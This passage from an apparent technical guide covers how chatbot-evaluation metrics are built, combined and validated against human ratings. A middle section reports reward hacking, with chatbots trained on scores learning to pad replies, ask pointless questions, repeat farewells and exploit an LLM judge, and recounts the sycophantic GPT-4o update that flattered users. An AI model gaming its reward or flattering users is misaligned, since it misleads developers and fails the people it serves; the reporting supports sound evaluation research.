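Measures come in different units, so the first step is usually to convert each one to a z-score, its distance from the average in standard deviations:

z = (value − average) / standard deviation

The predicted rating is then a weighted sum:

predicted rating = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Linear regression estimates the constant b and the weights from conversations that people have already rated, by minimizing the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual ratings.

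Suppose that for a collection of support chats rated from 1 to 5, b is 3.2. The weight is 0.2 for the sentiment of the user's messages and −0.6 for the number of messages in which the user corrects the chatbot or repeats a request. In the billing conversation, the customer's mean sentiment was 0.31. If the average for all chats is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the z-score is 1. The customer also sent two correcting or repeating messages. If the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.75, that z-score is 2. The predicted rating is:

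3.2 + 0.2×1 − 0.6×2 = 2.2

The polite wording raises the prediction slightly, but the two repeated requests lower it much more. With weights of 0.4 and −0.4, the prediction for the same conversation would be 2.8.

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) introduced this approach for spoken dialogue systems. Its formula adds a weighted score for task success and subtracts weighted penalties, such as the number of utterances used to repair misunderstandings. The weights come from regressing users' satisfaction ratings on these measures. To measure task success, the researchers give each user a task, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan, and check whether the user and the system exchanged the right details. A developer who has only transcripts of real conversations can't measure success this way.

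Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data from 16 users of two train-timetable systems. System A conveyed the right details more often, but its conversations averaged 27 repair utterances, compared with 10 for system B. The fitted weights were 0.40 for task success and 0.78 for repairs, so B scored higher overall. They dropped the total number of utterances from the formula because it correlated at 0.91 with the number of repairs and added little.

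Task success and repairs accounted for 92% of the variation in satisfaction in this invented data. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* applied the method to real data from TOOT, a working system, where speech-recognition quality, task success and elapsed time accounted for only 55%.

Walker and colleagues warned against assuming that the weights would suit other systems or tasks, and later results support the warning. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests in which researchers fitted the formula to one system and applied it to another. The formula predicted satisfaction much better for TOOT than for a system called ANNIE. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (2025) fitted regression models to ratings of open-ended conversations. The models' scores correlated strongly with human ratings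 on the development data, but less strongly on new conversations. Choosing the method that did best during development didn't solve the problem.

### Scoring chatbots that talk to themselves

In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) combined many of the measures described in earlier sections. They built 12 chatbots for casual conversation, using three neural-network designs. Six learned from film dialogue and six from Reddit conversations. Half of each group had extra training to help them represent the emotion and meaning of each message.

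People chatted with these chatbots for at least three turns and then rated them for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy on a seven-point scale. This produced 565 ratings, 36 to 56 per chatbot.

The researchers computed three groups of measures from the conversations:

- For sentiment, a network trained on tweets estimated which of 64 emojis would suit each message, and a weighted sum turned the result into a positive or negative score. Other measures tracked changes in this score and counted each "ha" in the user's messages as laughter.
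- For similarity, the program compared the user's message and the reply using sentence embeddings and three ways of combining word embeddings.
- For engagement, it checked whether the chatbot asked questions and counted the words in the user's messages.

The researchers used regression to combine the measures into a single score. To test it, they held out one chatbot at a time, fitted the weights to conversations with the other 11, and used those weights to score the one left out.

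They then removed people from the scoring step. Each chatbot generated 100 ten-turn conversations with itself, using each reply as the next input. The program applied the fitted weights to these conversations and averaged the results. There was no user, so the program had to calculate measures such as laughter from the chatbot's own text.

Across the 12 chatbots, this average had a Pearson correlation above 0.7 with human ratings of quality and above 0.8 with ratings of empathy. Earlier metrics, including embedding similarity to a reference answer, had correlations below 0.5. In principle, a developer could collect ratings once and then compare new chatbots without recruiting more raters, although a correlation estimated from only 12 chatbots is very imprecise.

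The combined score may simply have picked up the difference between Reddit and film dialogue, without being much good at ranking chatbots trained on the same material. People clearly preferred the chatbots trained on Reddit, whose average quality ratings ranged from 2.53 to 2.86, compared with 2.02 to 2.55 for those trained on film dialogue. A score that recorded only which collection a chatbot was trained on would have a correlation of 0.83 with these averages. Holding out one chatbot doesn't exclude this explanation, because the other 11 always include both kinds.

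Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that the weights hardly changed when they left out different chatbots, but they advise against using the weights to judge what matters in a conversation, because several measures overlap. If two measures of word similarity are almost identical, weights of 0.3 and 0.3 give nearly the same predictions as 0.6 and 0, or even 1.0 and −0.4. The −0.4 would make the second measure look harmful, even though it is almost the same as the first.

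The other warning is that more similarity is not always better. When people talked to the chatbots, the best conversations had higher similarity between the user's messages and the replies. But when a chatbot talked to itself, extreme similarity, which can come from repetition, was associated with lower human ratings, especially for diversity.

### Weighting each measure by its past performance

Regression isn't the only way to choose weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *MME-CRS*, combined seven scores covering fluency, relevance, topic coherence, engagement and specificity. They first calculated each score's Spearman correlation, r, with human ratings on existing data. The weight of score k is:

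wₖ = rₖᵈ / (r₁ᵈ + r₂ᵈ + …)

Scores with negative correlations get no weight, and a larger d gives more of the weight to the scores with the highest correlations. If two scores have correlations of 0.4 and 0.2, their weights are 0.67 and 0.33 when d is 1, and 0.8 and 0.2 when d is 2.

The method won a 2021–22 competition in dialogue evaluation. Its average correlation with human ratings on five new collections, multiplied by 100, was 31.0, compared with 29.9 for the second-placed team and 27.6 for equal weights. The winning score used a d of 2 throughout. Choosing a separate d for each quality and collection during development gave 29.6, another case in which closer fitting didn't improve results on new data.

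Zhang and colleagues also removed scores to see which ones mattered. The average fell from 31.0 to 29.5 without relevance, to 27.8 without topic coherence, and to 11.1 without both. Each could largely replace the other, so removing them only one at a time would have made neither seem very important.

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to 48 existing metrics and new criteria that a language model writes for the task and an LLM judge applies. The program selects the most promising measures and weights them by a version of partial least squares in which each standardised measure's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the ratings. The method suits overlapping measures and needs only about 80 ratings.

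Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs that a metric ranks in the same order as people minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. For the helpfulness of chatbot replies, the combined score reached a coefficient of 0.342 using the language model Qwen3-32B. A single LLM judge based on the same model reached 0.334, and the best existing metric reached 0.327. All three put roughly two pairs in three in the right order, so combining measures added almost nothing. Combining helped more with product descriptions, where the coefficient rose from 0.272 for the single judge to 0.382 for the combined score. A developer who already has a good judge should check that a combination improves on it before adding the complexity.

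### What happens when a chatbot trains on the score

In reinforcement learning, a program writes replies, receives a number called a reward for each one, and adjusts itself to make high-reward replies more likely. If the reward is a combined score, the program learns whatever raises the score, including behaviour its designers did not intend.

The invented formula for support chats is easy to exploit. Suppose the billing customer had written only "Thanks" after B1 and left without a refund. The sentiment of that message is 0.44, so its z-score is 1.65. The z-score for corrections and repeated requests is −0.67, because there are none. The predicted rating is 3.2 + 0.2×1.65 + 0.6×0.67, or 3.9, well above the 2.2 for the customer who kept asking. A chatbot trained to maximize this rating could learn to get customers to give up politely without solving their problems.

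In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on a combined score much like the one in the self-talk study. The reward gave roughly equal weight to seven measures: questions by the chatbot, similarity between the user's message and the reply, laughter, positive sentiment, improving sentiment, the number of words the user wrote and the length of the conversation. The training data were 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply.

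One version, trained only to maximise the reward, learned to ask a question in every reply and to make each reply as long as the program allowed, even when the result made little sense. One reply began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting". Questions were an easy way to earn reward because a question word and a question mark each earned half a point, regardless of what was asked.

Other versions also had to stay close to the original language model. Training maximised

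reward / c − D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and original models' word probabilities, and c sets how much the reward counts. These chatbots wrote more plausible sentences but became more cheerful, polite and supportive, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to the positive reactions that such language had drawn from users. Their average quality ratings were 2.33 to 2.60 out of 7, compared with 1.87 for the version without the constraint.

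However, people did not rate the constrained chatbots above the model they started from, even though the chatbots drew more of the reactions that the reward counted, such as positive wording and laughter. Jaques and colleagues conclude that the reward leaves out part of what makes a good conversation.

The researchers also trained chatbots on one measure at a time. The chatbot trained on user sentiment had the highest quality rating, 2.47, and the one trained on similarity to the user's message had the lowest, 1.93. The margins of error were about ±0.3, so the full ranking is uncertain, but the low rating for similarity is unsurprising because that measure rewards echoing the user.

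These were small, weak chatbots by current standards, but a newer study found the same kind of problem with an LLM judge. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small language model to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. The judge compared each prediction with the person's actual words and awarded up to 1 point for similar meaning and up to 1 point for including the same information.

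The reward rose steadily, to about 1.4 out of 2 for a model that answered directly and 1.8 for one that reasoned first, but both models became worse at the task. The average log-probability they assigned to the real human replies, where values closer to zero are better, fell from −3.56 before training to −4.4 and −10.2 respectively. In blind comparisons, two people chose the untrained model's reply over the real one 36.5% of the time, but never chose a reply from either model trained with the judge.

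The models had learned to write very long replies, reaffirm details, ask needless questions and repeat recent turns word for word. Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of these tricks with filters and a reward based on length, but new ones appeared. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that the researchers found too expensive to use in training. A better judge may therefore delay the problem, but they didn't train a model against one to test how long the delay would last.

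The researchers checked the judge before training. Claude's scores for similarity and completeness correlated above 0.5 with human ratings on 50 examples, and the small judge's scores agreed with Claude's to a similar degree. But these checks used ordinary replies, and training pushed the chatbot towards unusual ones that the judge would overrate. A score's agreement with human ratings before training is therefore weak evidence that it will agree with them afterwards.

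Training the model directly on people's real replies worked much better. The log-probability rose to −1.72, or −1.24 for a version that reasoned first, and people preferred these models' replies to the real ones almost half the time. Scores can also work as rewards in some settings. Ryan and colleagues report that optimising a system on their combined metric worked as well as using a reward that a program could verify.

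### Training on users' reactions

Developers can also train on what users click. This removes the risk of misreading users' words, but a click is still only a sign of satisfaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. For ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to get hearts, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts.

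The researchers then used the predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3). In a live test, users gave 9.7% more hearts when the new reward was weighted 0.1, and 28% more when it was weighted 0.3. Unlike the judge in the previous study, this reward increased the behaviour it was designed to predict. But scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the chatbot's tone became more bubbly. Because users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, strong optimisation also made the chatbot repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

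OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users by flattering them, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger or encouraging impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

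The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. User ratings aren't a linguistic metric, and because several changes happened at once, the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also used thumbs ratings to help decide whether to release the model, which shows how the same evidence can mislead a developer both in training a model and in deciding whether to release it.

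OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that it will add such tests and will block a release over problems that testers notice, even when the metrics look good.

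## Checking a metric against human ratings

A validation study compares a metric's scores with people's ratings of the same conversations, using a statistic such as a correlation to measure how well they agree. The same metric can get very different results depending on which conversations are sampled, who rates them and how many chatbots they come from.

### Planning the ratings

A developer starts by naming the construct, because it determines what to ask the raters. For relevance, the developer could ask about each reply in the billing conversation, "Does this reply address what the customer asked for, whether or not it is correct?" With a vaguer question, such as "Is this a good reply?", one person might rate the tone and another the accuracy. Even with the more specific question, raters might disagree about B2, which mentions the double charge but ignores the refund, so the instructions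 should explain how to rate a partial answer.

Some qualities are hard to tell apart even when each has its own question. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DSTC12, a competition to build metrics for ten qualities of a whole conversation. Students talked to a chatbot and rated, among other things, how skilled, talented and capable it seemed. The organisers built a simple metric by prompting Llama 3, a Meta language model. Their prompt described both skill and talent as providing accurate and relevant information, but the students' questions did not include this description. The metric's Spearman correlation with the students' ratings was −0.10 for skill and 0.10 for talent.

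A small trial can show whether people can use a rating scale. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) asked raters to compare chatbots' replies with replies by professional scriptwriters. In paid trials, raters found a five-point scale for style confusing, so the researchers reduced it to three points. They also made reasonableness a yes-or-no question because raters struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable.

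The sample should come from the chatbots and users that the developer wants to evaluate, and it should include ordinary conversations as well as extreme ones. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) used recorded conversations between strangers and the speakers' own ratings of their success. One LLM judge, Qwen2.5-Omni, scored the more successful conversation higher in 94% of pairs that matched one of the 91 best with one of the 35 worst, but in 66% of pairs drawn from the whole collection that differed at least modestly in success. A developer who adds extra failures to a sample so that raters see enough of them should therefore weight them back to their real share before reporting the metric's performance.

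Users are the natural raters for satisfaction because they know how they felt. Outside raters have an advantage in judging relevance because several of them can rate the same reply using the same detailed instructions.

### A rating method with repeatable results

Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, had paid workers talk to chatbots and rate their own conversations. They asked each worker to hold six conversations on topics the worker chose, sending at least ten messages in each. After each conversation, workers rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed with seven statements, such as "The chatbot stays on topic."

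One of the six chatbots was deliberately broken and replied with random lines from other dialogues, with some words replaced. Ji and colleagues kept a worker's ratings only if the worker had rated this chatbot significantly lower than the other five. This check catches people who click at random or give everything high marks. It excluded about 30% of the workers in the first round and 44% in the second, so those who remained may have been more discerning than ordinary users.

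The researchers then converted each worker's ratings to z-scores. If one worker averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and another averages 40 with a standard deviation of 20, an 80 from the first and a 60 from the second both become 1. This works because each worker rated several chatbots. If a company's users each rate only one conversation, the company can't tell whether a low rating came from a harsh rater or an unhappy customer.

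Ji and colleagues studied ten chatbots, made from five designs, each with and without an invented personality. When they repeated the whole procedure, the chatbots' average ratings in the two rounds had a Pearson correlation of 0.969. Individual workers agreed less closely, with correlations most often between 0.6 and 0.7, but averaging over many conversations cancelled most of their differences.

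The chatbots also differed a lot, which made the result easier to repeat. In the first round, six had average z-scores between 0.17 and 0.53, and the other four between −0.24 and −0.09. A developer comparing two similar versions of one chatbot would need more conversations to get an equally stable ranking.

### Measuring agreement between raters

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer, but this can be high by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

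kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each mark 90 of 100 replies as relevant, and they agree on 86 replies. Chance agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.22. If each had marked only half the replies as relevant, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72. Kappa can therefore be low because nearly all the replies were good, which left the raters few bad ones to agree on.

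Krippendorff's alpha also works with more than two raters, missing ratings and numerical scales. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the data. For numerical scales, disagreement is the squared difference. If one person rates four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, Dₒ is 1 and Dₑ is 3.43, so alpha is 0.71. The correlation between their ratings is 1 because a constant gap doesn't affect it.

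The difference matters when a developer wants to use a metric's actual values. In the study by Züfle and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni's scores for transcripts had a Spearman correlation of 0.24 with the speakers' ratings but an alpha of only 0.07, partly because its scores were consistently too low.

Disagreement among raters can also identify difficult cases. Subasic and colleagues had five people rate each reply. The average kappa was 0.33, and all five agreed about a quarter of the time. An LLM judge using a five-point scale matched their rating 63% of the time when all five agreed, but matched the most common rating only 34% of the time when just two did. Testing a metric only on replies that everyone agrees about would make it look much better than it is on the rest.

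### How noisy ratings limit a correlation

Even a perfect metric can't correlate perfectly with ratings that contain random errors. The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between the items, and it equals the correlation expected between two independent repeats of the rating process. The expected correlation is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of metric)

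If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.6, a perfect metric would show a correlation of √0.6, or about 0.77, with them. A metric with a true correlation of 0.5 would show about 0.39.

A metric can agree with a human rater more closely than two raters agree with each other. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.6 because each contains random errors, a perfect metric would correlate at 0.77 with either of them. So a metric that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other may still have plenty of room for improvement.

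Averaging several raters reduces the noise. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between individual raters is 0.33, averaging three raters gives a reliability of 0.60 and averaging ten gives 0.83, which raises the limit on a perfect metric's correlation with the ratings from 0.77 to 0.91. These figures assume that the raters' errors are independent. If raters share a bias towards long replies, for example, adding raters won't remove it, and a metric with the same bias may exceed the calculated limit.

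Reliability also helps explain a poor result. The ratings collected by Ji and colleagues were so repeatable that the limit was about 0.98 for chatbot averages. Yet the correlation with these averages was −0.88 for BLEU-4, −0.23 for USR and at best 0.59 for FED. Random errors in the ratings can't account for such results. (BLEU was at a further disadvantage because the researchers calculated it on a standard test set instead of the rated conversations.)

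### How precise a correlation is

A correlation calculated from a sample is only an estimate. The usual way to find its margin of error is the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that errors become roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The 95% interval for z runs from z − 1.96/√(n − 3) to z + 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of items. Reversing the transformation gives the interval for r. For a correlation of 0.7 over 12 chatbots, z is 0.87 and the margin is 1.96/3, or 0.65. The interval for r runs from 0.21 to 0.91, so the metric could correlate weakly or very strongly with human ratings. For a correlation of 0.3 over 100 responses, the interval runs from 0.11 to 0.47.

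Small checks can easily mislead developers choosing a metric. Before training chatbots on an LLM judge's scores, Gandhi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge of four qualities on 50 examples. Its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style, so they used the other two qualities as rewards. With 50 examples, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.34 runs from 0.07 to 0.56, so the judge could have been nearly useless or fairly good at rating intentionality.

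The Fisher formula also assumes that the items are independent, but turns from the same conversation are not. A user in a bad mood, for example, may rate every reply harshly. If a sample contains 100 conversations with ten rated replies each, and ratings within a conversation correlate at 0.3, the 1,000 replies estimate the average rating only as precisely as about 270 independent replies would.

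Bootstrapping by conversation avoids this problem. A program draws 100 conversations at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping all the turns of each conversation together. It calculates the correlation, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. If the same people each held several conversations, the program should draw people instead.

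Confidence intervals generalise to new chatbots only if the resampling includes the chatbots too. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) tested this on programs that summarise news. It calculated 95% intervals from half the programs and half the articles, then checked whether they contained the correlation in the other half. For correlations between programs' average scores, intervals from resampling only the articles contained the correlation 58% to 70% of the time. Resampling the programs too raised this to between 82% and 98%.

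### Ties and averaged ratings

People often give several replies the same rating, which can lower the correlation for a metric that makes finer distinctions. Suppose people rate four replies 3, 3, 4 and 4. A metric that scores them 1, 1, 2 and 2 has a Spearman correlation of 1 with the ratings, while a metric that scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a correlation of only 0.89. The second reply may really be slightly better than the first, but the ratings are too coarse to show it. One solution is to count only the pairs of replies that people rated differently, since both metrics order all of those pairs the same way people did.

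Averaging several raters' scores breaks many ties, but the small differences this creates may not be real. Three raters using a five-point scale can produce 13 different averages. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability*, tested this by comparing pairs of news summaries again by hand. The new judgements agreed with the original order 88% of the time when the averages differed by one point, and 42% of the time when they differed by a third of a point.

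Hu and colleagues recommend testing two abilities separately: giving the right broad rating and ordering texts of similar quality. For broad ratings, they use a weighted kappa, which penalises a metric less for confusing 5 with 4 than for confusing 5 with 3. The two tests can rank judge models differently. In their test on summaries, Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, came second of seven for broad ratings but fifth for ordering pairs.

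An LLM judge that gives only whole numbers also produces many ties. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) had judges rate each text up to ten times and averaged the ratings. This generally raised the Pearson and Spearman correlations with human ratings for individual texts, so two studies of the same judge may report different correlations because one collected more ratings per text.

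### Comparing two metrics

Suppose two metrics have correlations of 0.70 and 0.72 with the same 500 human ratings, an example from *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020). Each is clearly above zero, but that doesn't show that one is better than the other. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) distinguishes these two questions and recommends the Williams test for the second. The test calculates

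t = (r₁ − r₂) × √[(n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / (2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r₁ + r₂)²(1 − r₁₂)³)]

K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the metrics' correlations with the ratings, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. With 500 ratings, a t above about 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If the two metrics correlate with each other at 0.5, the size of t is 0.73, and chance could easily explain the difference. If they correlate at 0.95, it is 2.04, which is just significant. Metrics that nearly always agree make most of the same errors, so even a small difference in their correlations with the ratings can be significant.

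A non-significant difference doesn't show that two metrics are equally good. Zhang and Traum used the Williams test to compare correlations between people and LLM judges on only 20 conversations, too few to detect anything except a very large difference. They found no significant differences and concluded that the judges could reliably approximate human judgement. Deutsch and colleagues found that the Williams test has little power when correlations are modest, as they usually are for dialogue. In a simulation, the test almost never detected that a deliberately damaged metric was worse than the original.

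They recommend a permutation test instead. After converting both metrics to the same scale, a program randomly swaps their scores for about half the texts and recalculates the difference between their correlations with human ratings. It repeats this many times and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the original one. If this happens in only 2% of repeats, chance is an unlikely explanation for the original difference.

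Comparing many metrics can also produce false findings. With 23 metrics there are 253 pairs, so about 13 pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level even if all the metrics were equally good. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the differences reported.

### Why a metric can rank chatbots but not replies

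A metric's correlation with human ratings can depend heavily on whether it is measured across single responses or across each source's average. Yeh and colleagues compared 23 metrics using chatbots from 2021 or earlier. On one set of 300 responses from five sources, USR had a Pearson correlation of 0.41 with human ratings of single responses and 0.97 with the sources' average ratings.

Averaging explains most of the gap between a metric's correlation with human ratings across chatbots and its correlation across individual responses. Suppose chatbots' true quality varies with a variance of 1, and individual human ratings vary around each chatbot's average with a variance of 4. The metric's scores vary around the same averages, also with a variance of 4, but independently of the ratings. Across all responses, the correlation is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. If we average 100 responses per chatbot, the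 unrelated variance shrinks to 4/100, and the correlation rises to 1/1.04, or 0.96. The metric then ranks chatbots almost perfectly, but it is still useless for deciding which of one chatbot's replies are good.

Averaging over more conversations makes a metric's ranking more consistent, but it doesn't remove systematic errors. In DSTC12, for example, every metric gave Mistral's chatbot relatively high scores, while the students ranked it much lower.

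System-level correlations are also imprecise because studies include so few chatbots. With five chatbots, the confidence interval for USR's correlation of 0.97 runs from 0.58 to almost 1. Two of the datasets in the comparison contained only two chatbots, and a straight line always fits two points, so every system-level correlation was 1 or −1. On one of them, BLEU's correlation was 1 and METEOR's was −1, which shows only that they ranked the two chatbots in opposite orders. A developer comparing two versions faces the same limit, but can check how often the metric gave the higher score to the version people preferred in earlier comparisons.

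The right level depends on what the developer will do with the score.

| Decision | What the validation study should compare |
|---|---|
| Choosing between chatbots | Average scores and average ratings for many chatbots |
| Finding bad conversations to read | Conversations with the same chatbot |
| Choosing the best of several draft replies | Replies to the same context |

Researchers often pool all the responses, whichever chatbot or context they come from, and correlate the metric's scores with the human ratings. Pooling can make the results more consistent. When Gao and colleagues split datasets in half and ranked 32 metrics on each half, the two rankings matched best when they pooled the responses and used Pearson's coefficient. But pooling mixes differences between chatbots with differences between replies, so a consistent result may still not show how well a metric measures either one.

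### Moving to new chatbots and datasets

A metric can also match human ratings well on one dataset and poorly on another. In the comparison by Yeh and colleagues, the graph-based metric GRADE had a correlation of 0.60 with human ratings of replies to everyday dialogues. On a dataset of conversations from newer chatbots, its correlation was 0.13 for single responses and −0.03 for whole conversations, so most of the drop came with the change of dataset. GRADE was trained on the same collection of everyday dialogues used in the first test, and the second dataset had much longer contexts.

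DynaEval, which scores whole conversations, did better on that second dataset, at 0.50. But on 2,200 conversations from a different competition, it reached only 0.09. Yeh and colleagues found that most metrics did best on the data their developers had originally tested them on. The developers may have trained the metric on similar conversations, designed it with the test conversations in mind, or adjusted its settings to fit the ratings.

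DSTC12 tested this by having teams develop their metrics on 185 conversations with chatbots from 2023 and early 2024, then evaluating the metrics on 120 conversations with six chatbots from late 2024. Teams could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) describes one team's attempts, and the table gives some of the Spearman correlations between that team's metrics and human ratings.

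| Method | Quality | Development data | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted regression model | Relevance | 0.79 | −0.10 |
| Fitted regression model | Non-repetition | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Fitted regression model | Curiosity | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Prompted language model | Relevance | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Prompted language model | Curiosity | −0.02 | 0.37 |

The fitted models had almost certainly learned something specific to the development data. They may have learned differences in how students used the rating scale. Elizabeth and colleagues note that the scale for relevance ran from 0 to 100, yet most ratings were between 6 and 10. This suggests that some students had rated out of 10 and others out of 100. A model could then score well by detecting which batch a conversation came from, without measuring its relevance. Only one person rated each development conversation, so nobody could check how reliable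 the ratings were.

The competition's way of scoring also hid some failures. It averaged the size of each team's ten correlations and ignored their signs, because some teams might have reversed a scale by mistake. By this measure, the organisers' simple prompt won with 0.17, followed by the two teams with 0.15 and 0.14. If negative correlations count as negative, the averages fall to 0.12, 0.06 and 0.09, and the two teams change places.

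A stricter procedure is to leave out each chatbot in turn, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues did with the 12 chatbots in their self-talk study. Splitting the data by conversation is not enough, because the model can learn to identify a chatbot by its style and predict its average rating. Leaving out one chatbot may still be too easy a test if some of the others closely resemble it, so the metric also needs a final test on a separate dataset.

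Subasic and colleagues tested 12 metrics against human ratings in 2026. Their dataset, UPHELD, covers everyday tasks such as cancelling a subscription, with replies from models including GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. Raters judged how closely the content of each reply matched the scriptwriter's. The researchers also fitted several combinations of the metrics to these ratings, then applied the metrics and combinations unchanged to two other datasets. A random forest, one of the methods in the table, averages the predictions of many small decision trees.

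| Metric | UPHELD | LLM Arena | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of embeddings | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| LLM judge, yes or no | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| LLM judge, 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Combination by linear regression | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Combination by random forest | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The random forest was the best method on UPHELD and the worst on both other collections. Linear regression, which has much less freedom to fit the details of the data, still performed well on those two, but not for every type of rating. For style, its correlation fell from 0.50 on UPHELD to 0.28 and 0.32 on the others.

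Embedding similarity correlated better with human ratings than the LLM judges did on UPHELD, but the rating question favoured it. Raters compared a reply's content with a reference answer, which is close to what cosine similarity measures. The study describes its judges as reference-free, so they would have had no scriptwriter's reply to compare with. The study also used different correlation coefficients for numerical scores and yes-or-no answers, so comparisons between rows of the table are only approximate.

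### LLM judges in 2026

Recent studies differ widely in how closely LLM judges match human ratings. *MultiTalk* (2026), which tests speech models in conversations with several people, reports Spearman correlations with human scores of at least 0.84 for the judge Gemma-4-31B and 0.73 to 0.77 for Qwen3.5-27B. When Züfle and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B on the recorded conversations between strangers, its correlation with the speakers' ratings was only 0.28. Their best judge reached 0.32.

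The judging tasks in the two studies were very different. *MultiTalk* pooled 100 samples from five speech models, so a judge could do well partly by recognising which models were better. The strangers' conversations were all between people, and most were moderately successful. The speakers rated these themselves, and they may have enjoyed a conversation for reasons that don't show up in a transcript or recording. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's correlation with human ratings in one use will hold in another.

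Züfle and colleagues also tested judges on 200 phone-style conversations in which a person booked or changed a flight. Four current AI systems and a human agent each handled the same tasks, and raters compared the results in pairs. A single rater agreed with the majority of the others 84% of the time on which agent had done the task better. Choosing the shorter conversation was right 65% of the time, and no judge did better. The judges were fairly small open models, so stronger ones might succeed, but the comparison shows why every validation study should include a trivial baseline such as length. The right baseline also depends on the task, because longer conversations tended to be more successful in the strangers' dataset.

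A metric can match human ratings poorly even when those ratings are reliable. *StoryMI* (2026) had people and LLM judges rate computer-generated therapy conversations. The human and LLM ratings correlated at 0.33 for the depth of the conversation and 0.36 for its progress, but at close to zero for coherence, naturalness, empathy and adherence to the therapeutic method. On adherence, the human raters agreed well with one another, with a kappa of 0.79, so they shared a standard that the LLM judges failed to apply.

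Judges also use their scales differently, even when they rank conversations alike. Züfle and colleagues suggest having each new judge score the same 32 conversations, which already have human ratings, and then rescaling its scores to have the same average and standard deviation as those ratings. The human ratings average 0.785 with a standard deviation of 0.094. If a judge's scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, its score of 8 becomes 0.785 + 0.094, or about 0.88. This makes scores from different judges easier to compare, but it doesn't correct a judge that ranks the conversations badly, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

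## Checking that a metric measures what its name says

A metric can correlate with human ratings because it measures the right quality, or because it measures something else that raters also reward. Suppose people give higher relevance ratings to longer replies, which often contain more information. A program that only counts words will then correlate with those ratings without using the question. Before calling a score "relevance", a developer needs evidence that it tracks relevance even when the less relevant reply is longer, more fluent and has more copied wording.

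### How far length and copying can take a metric

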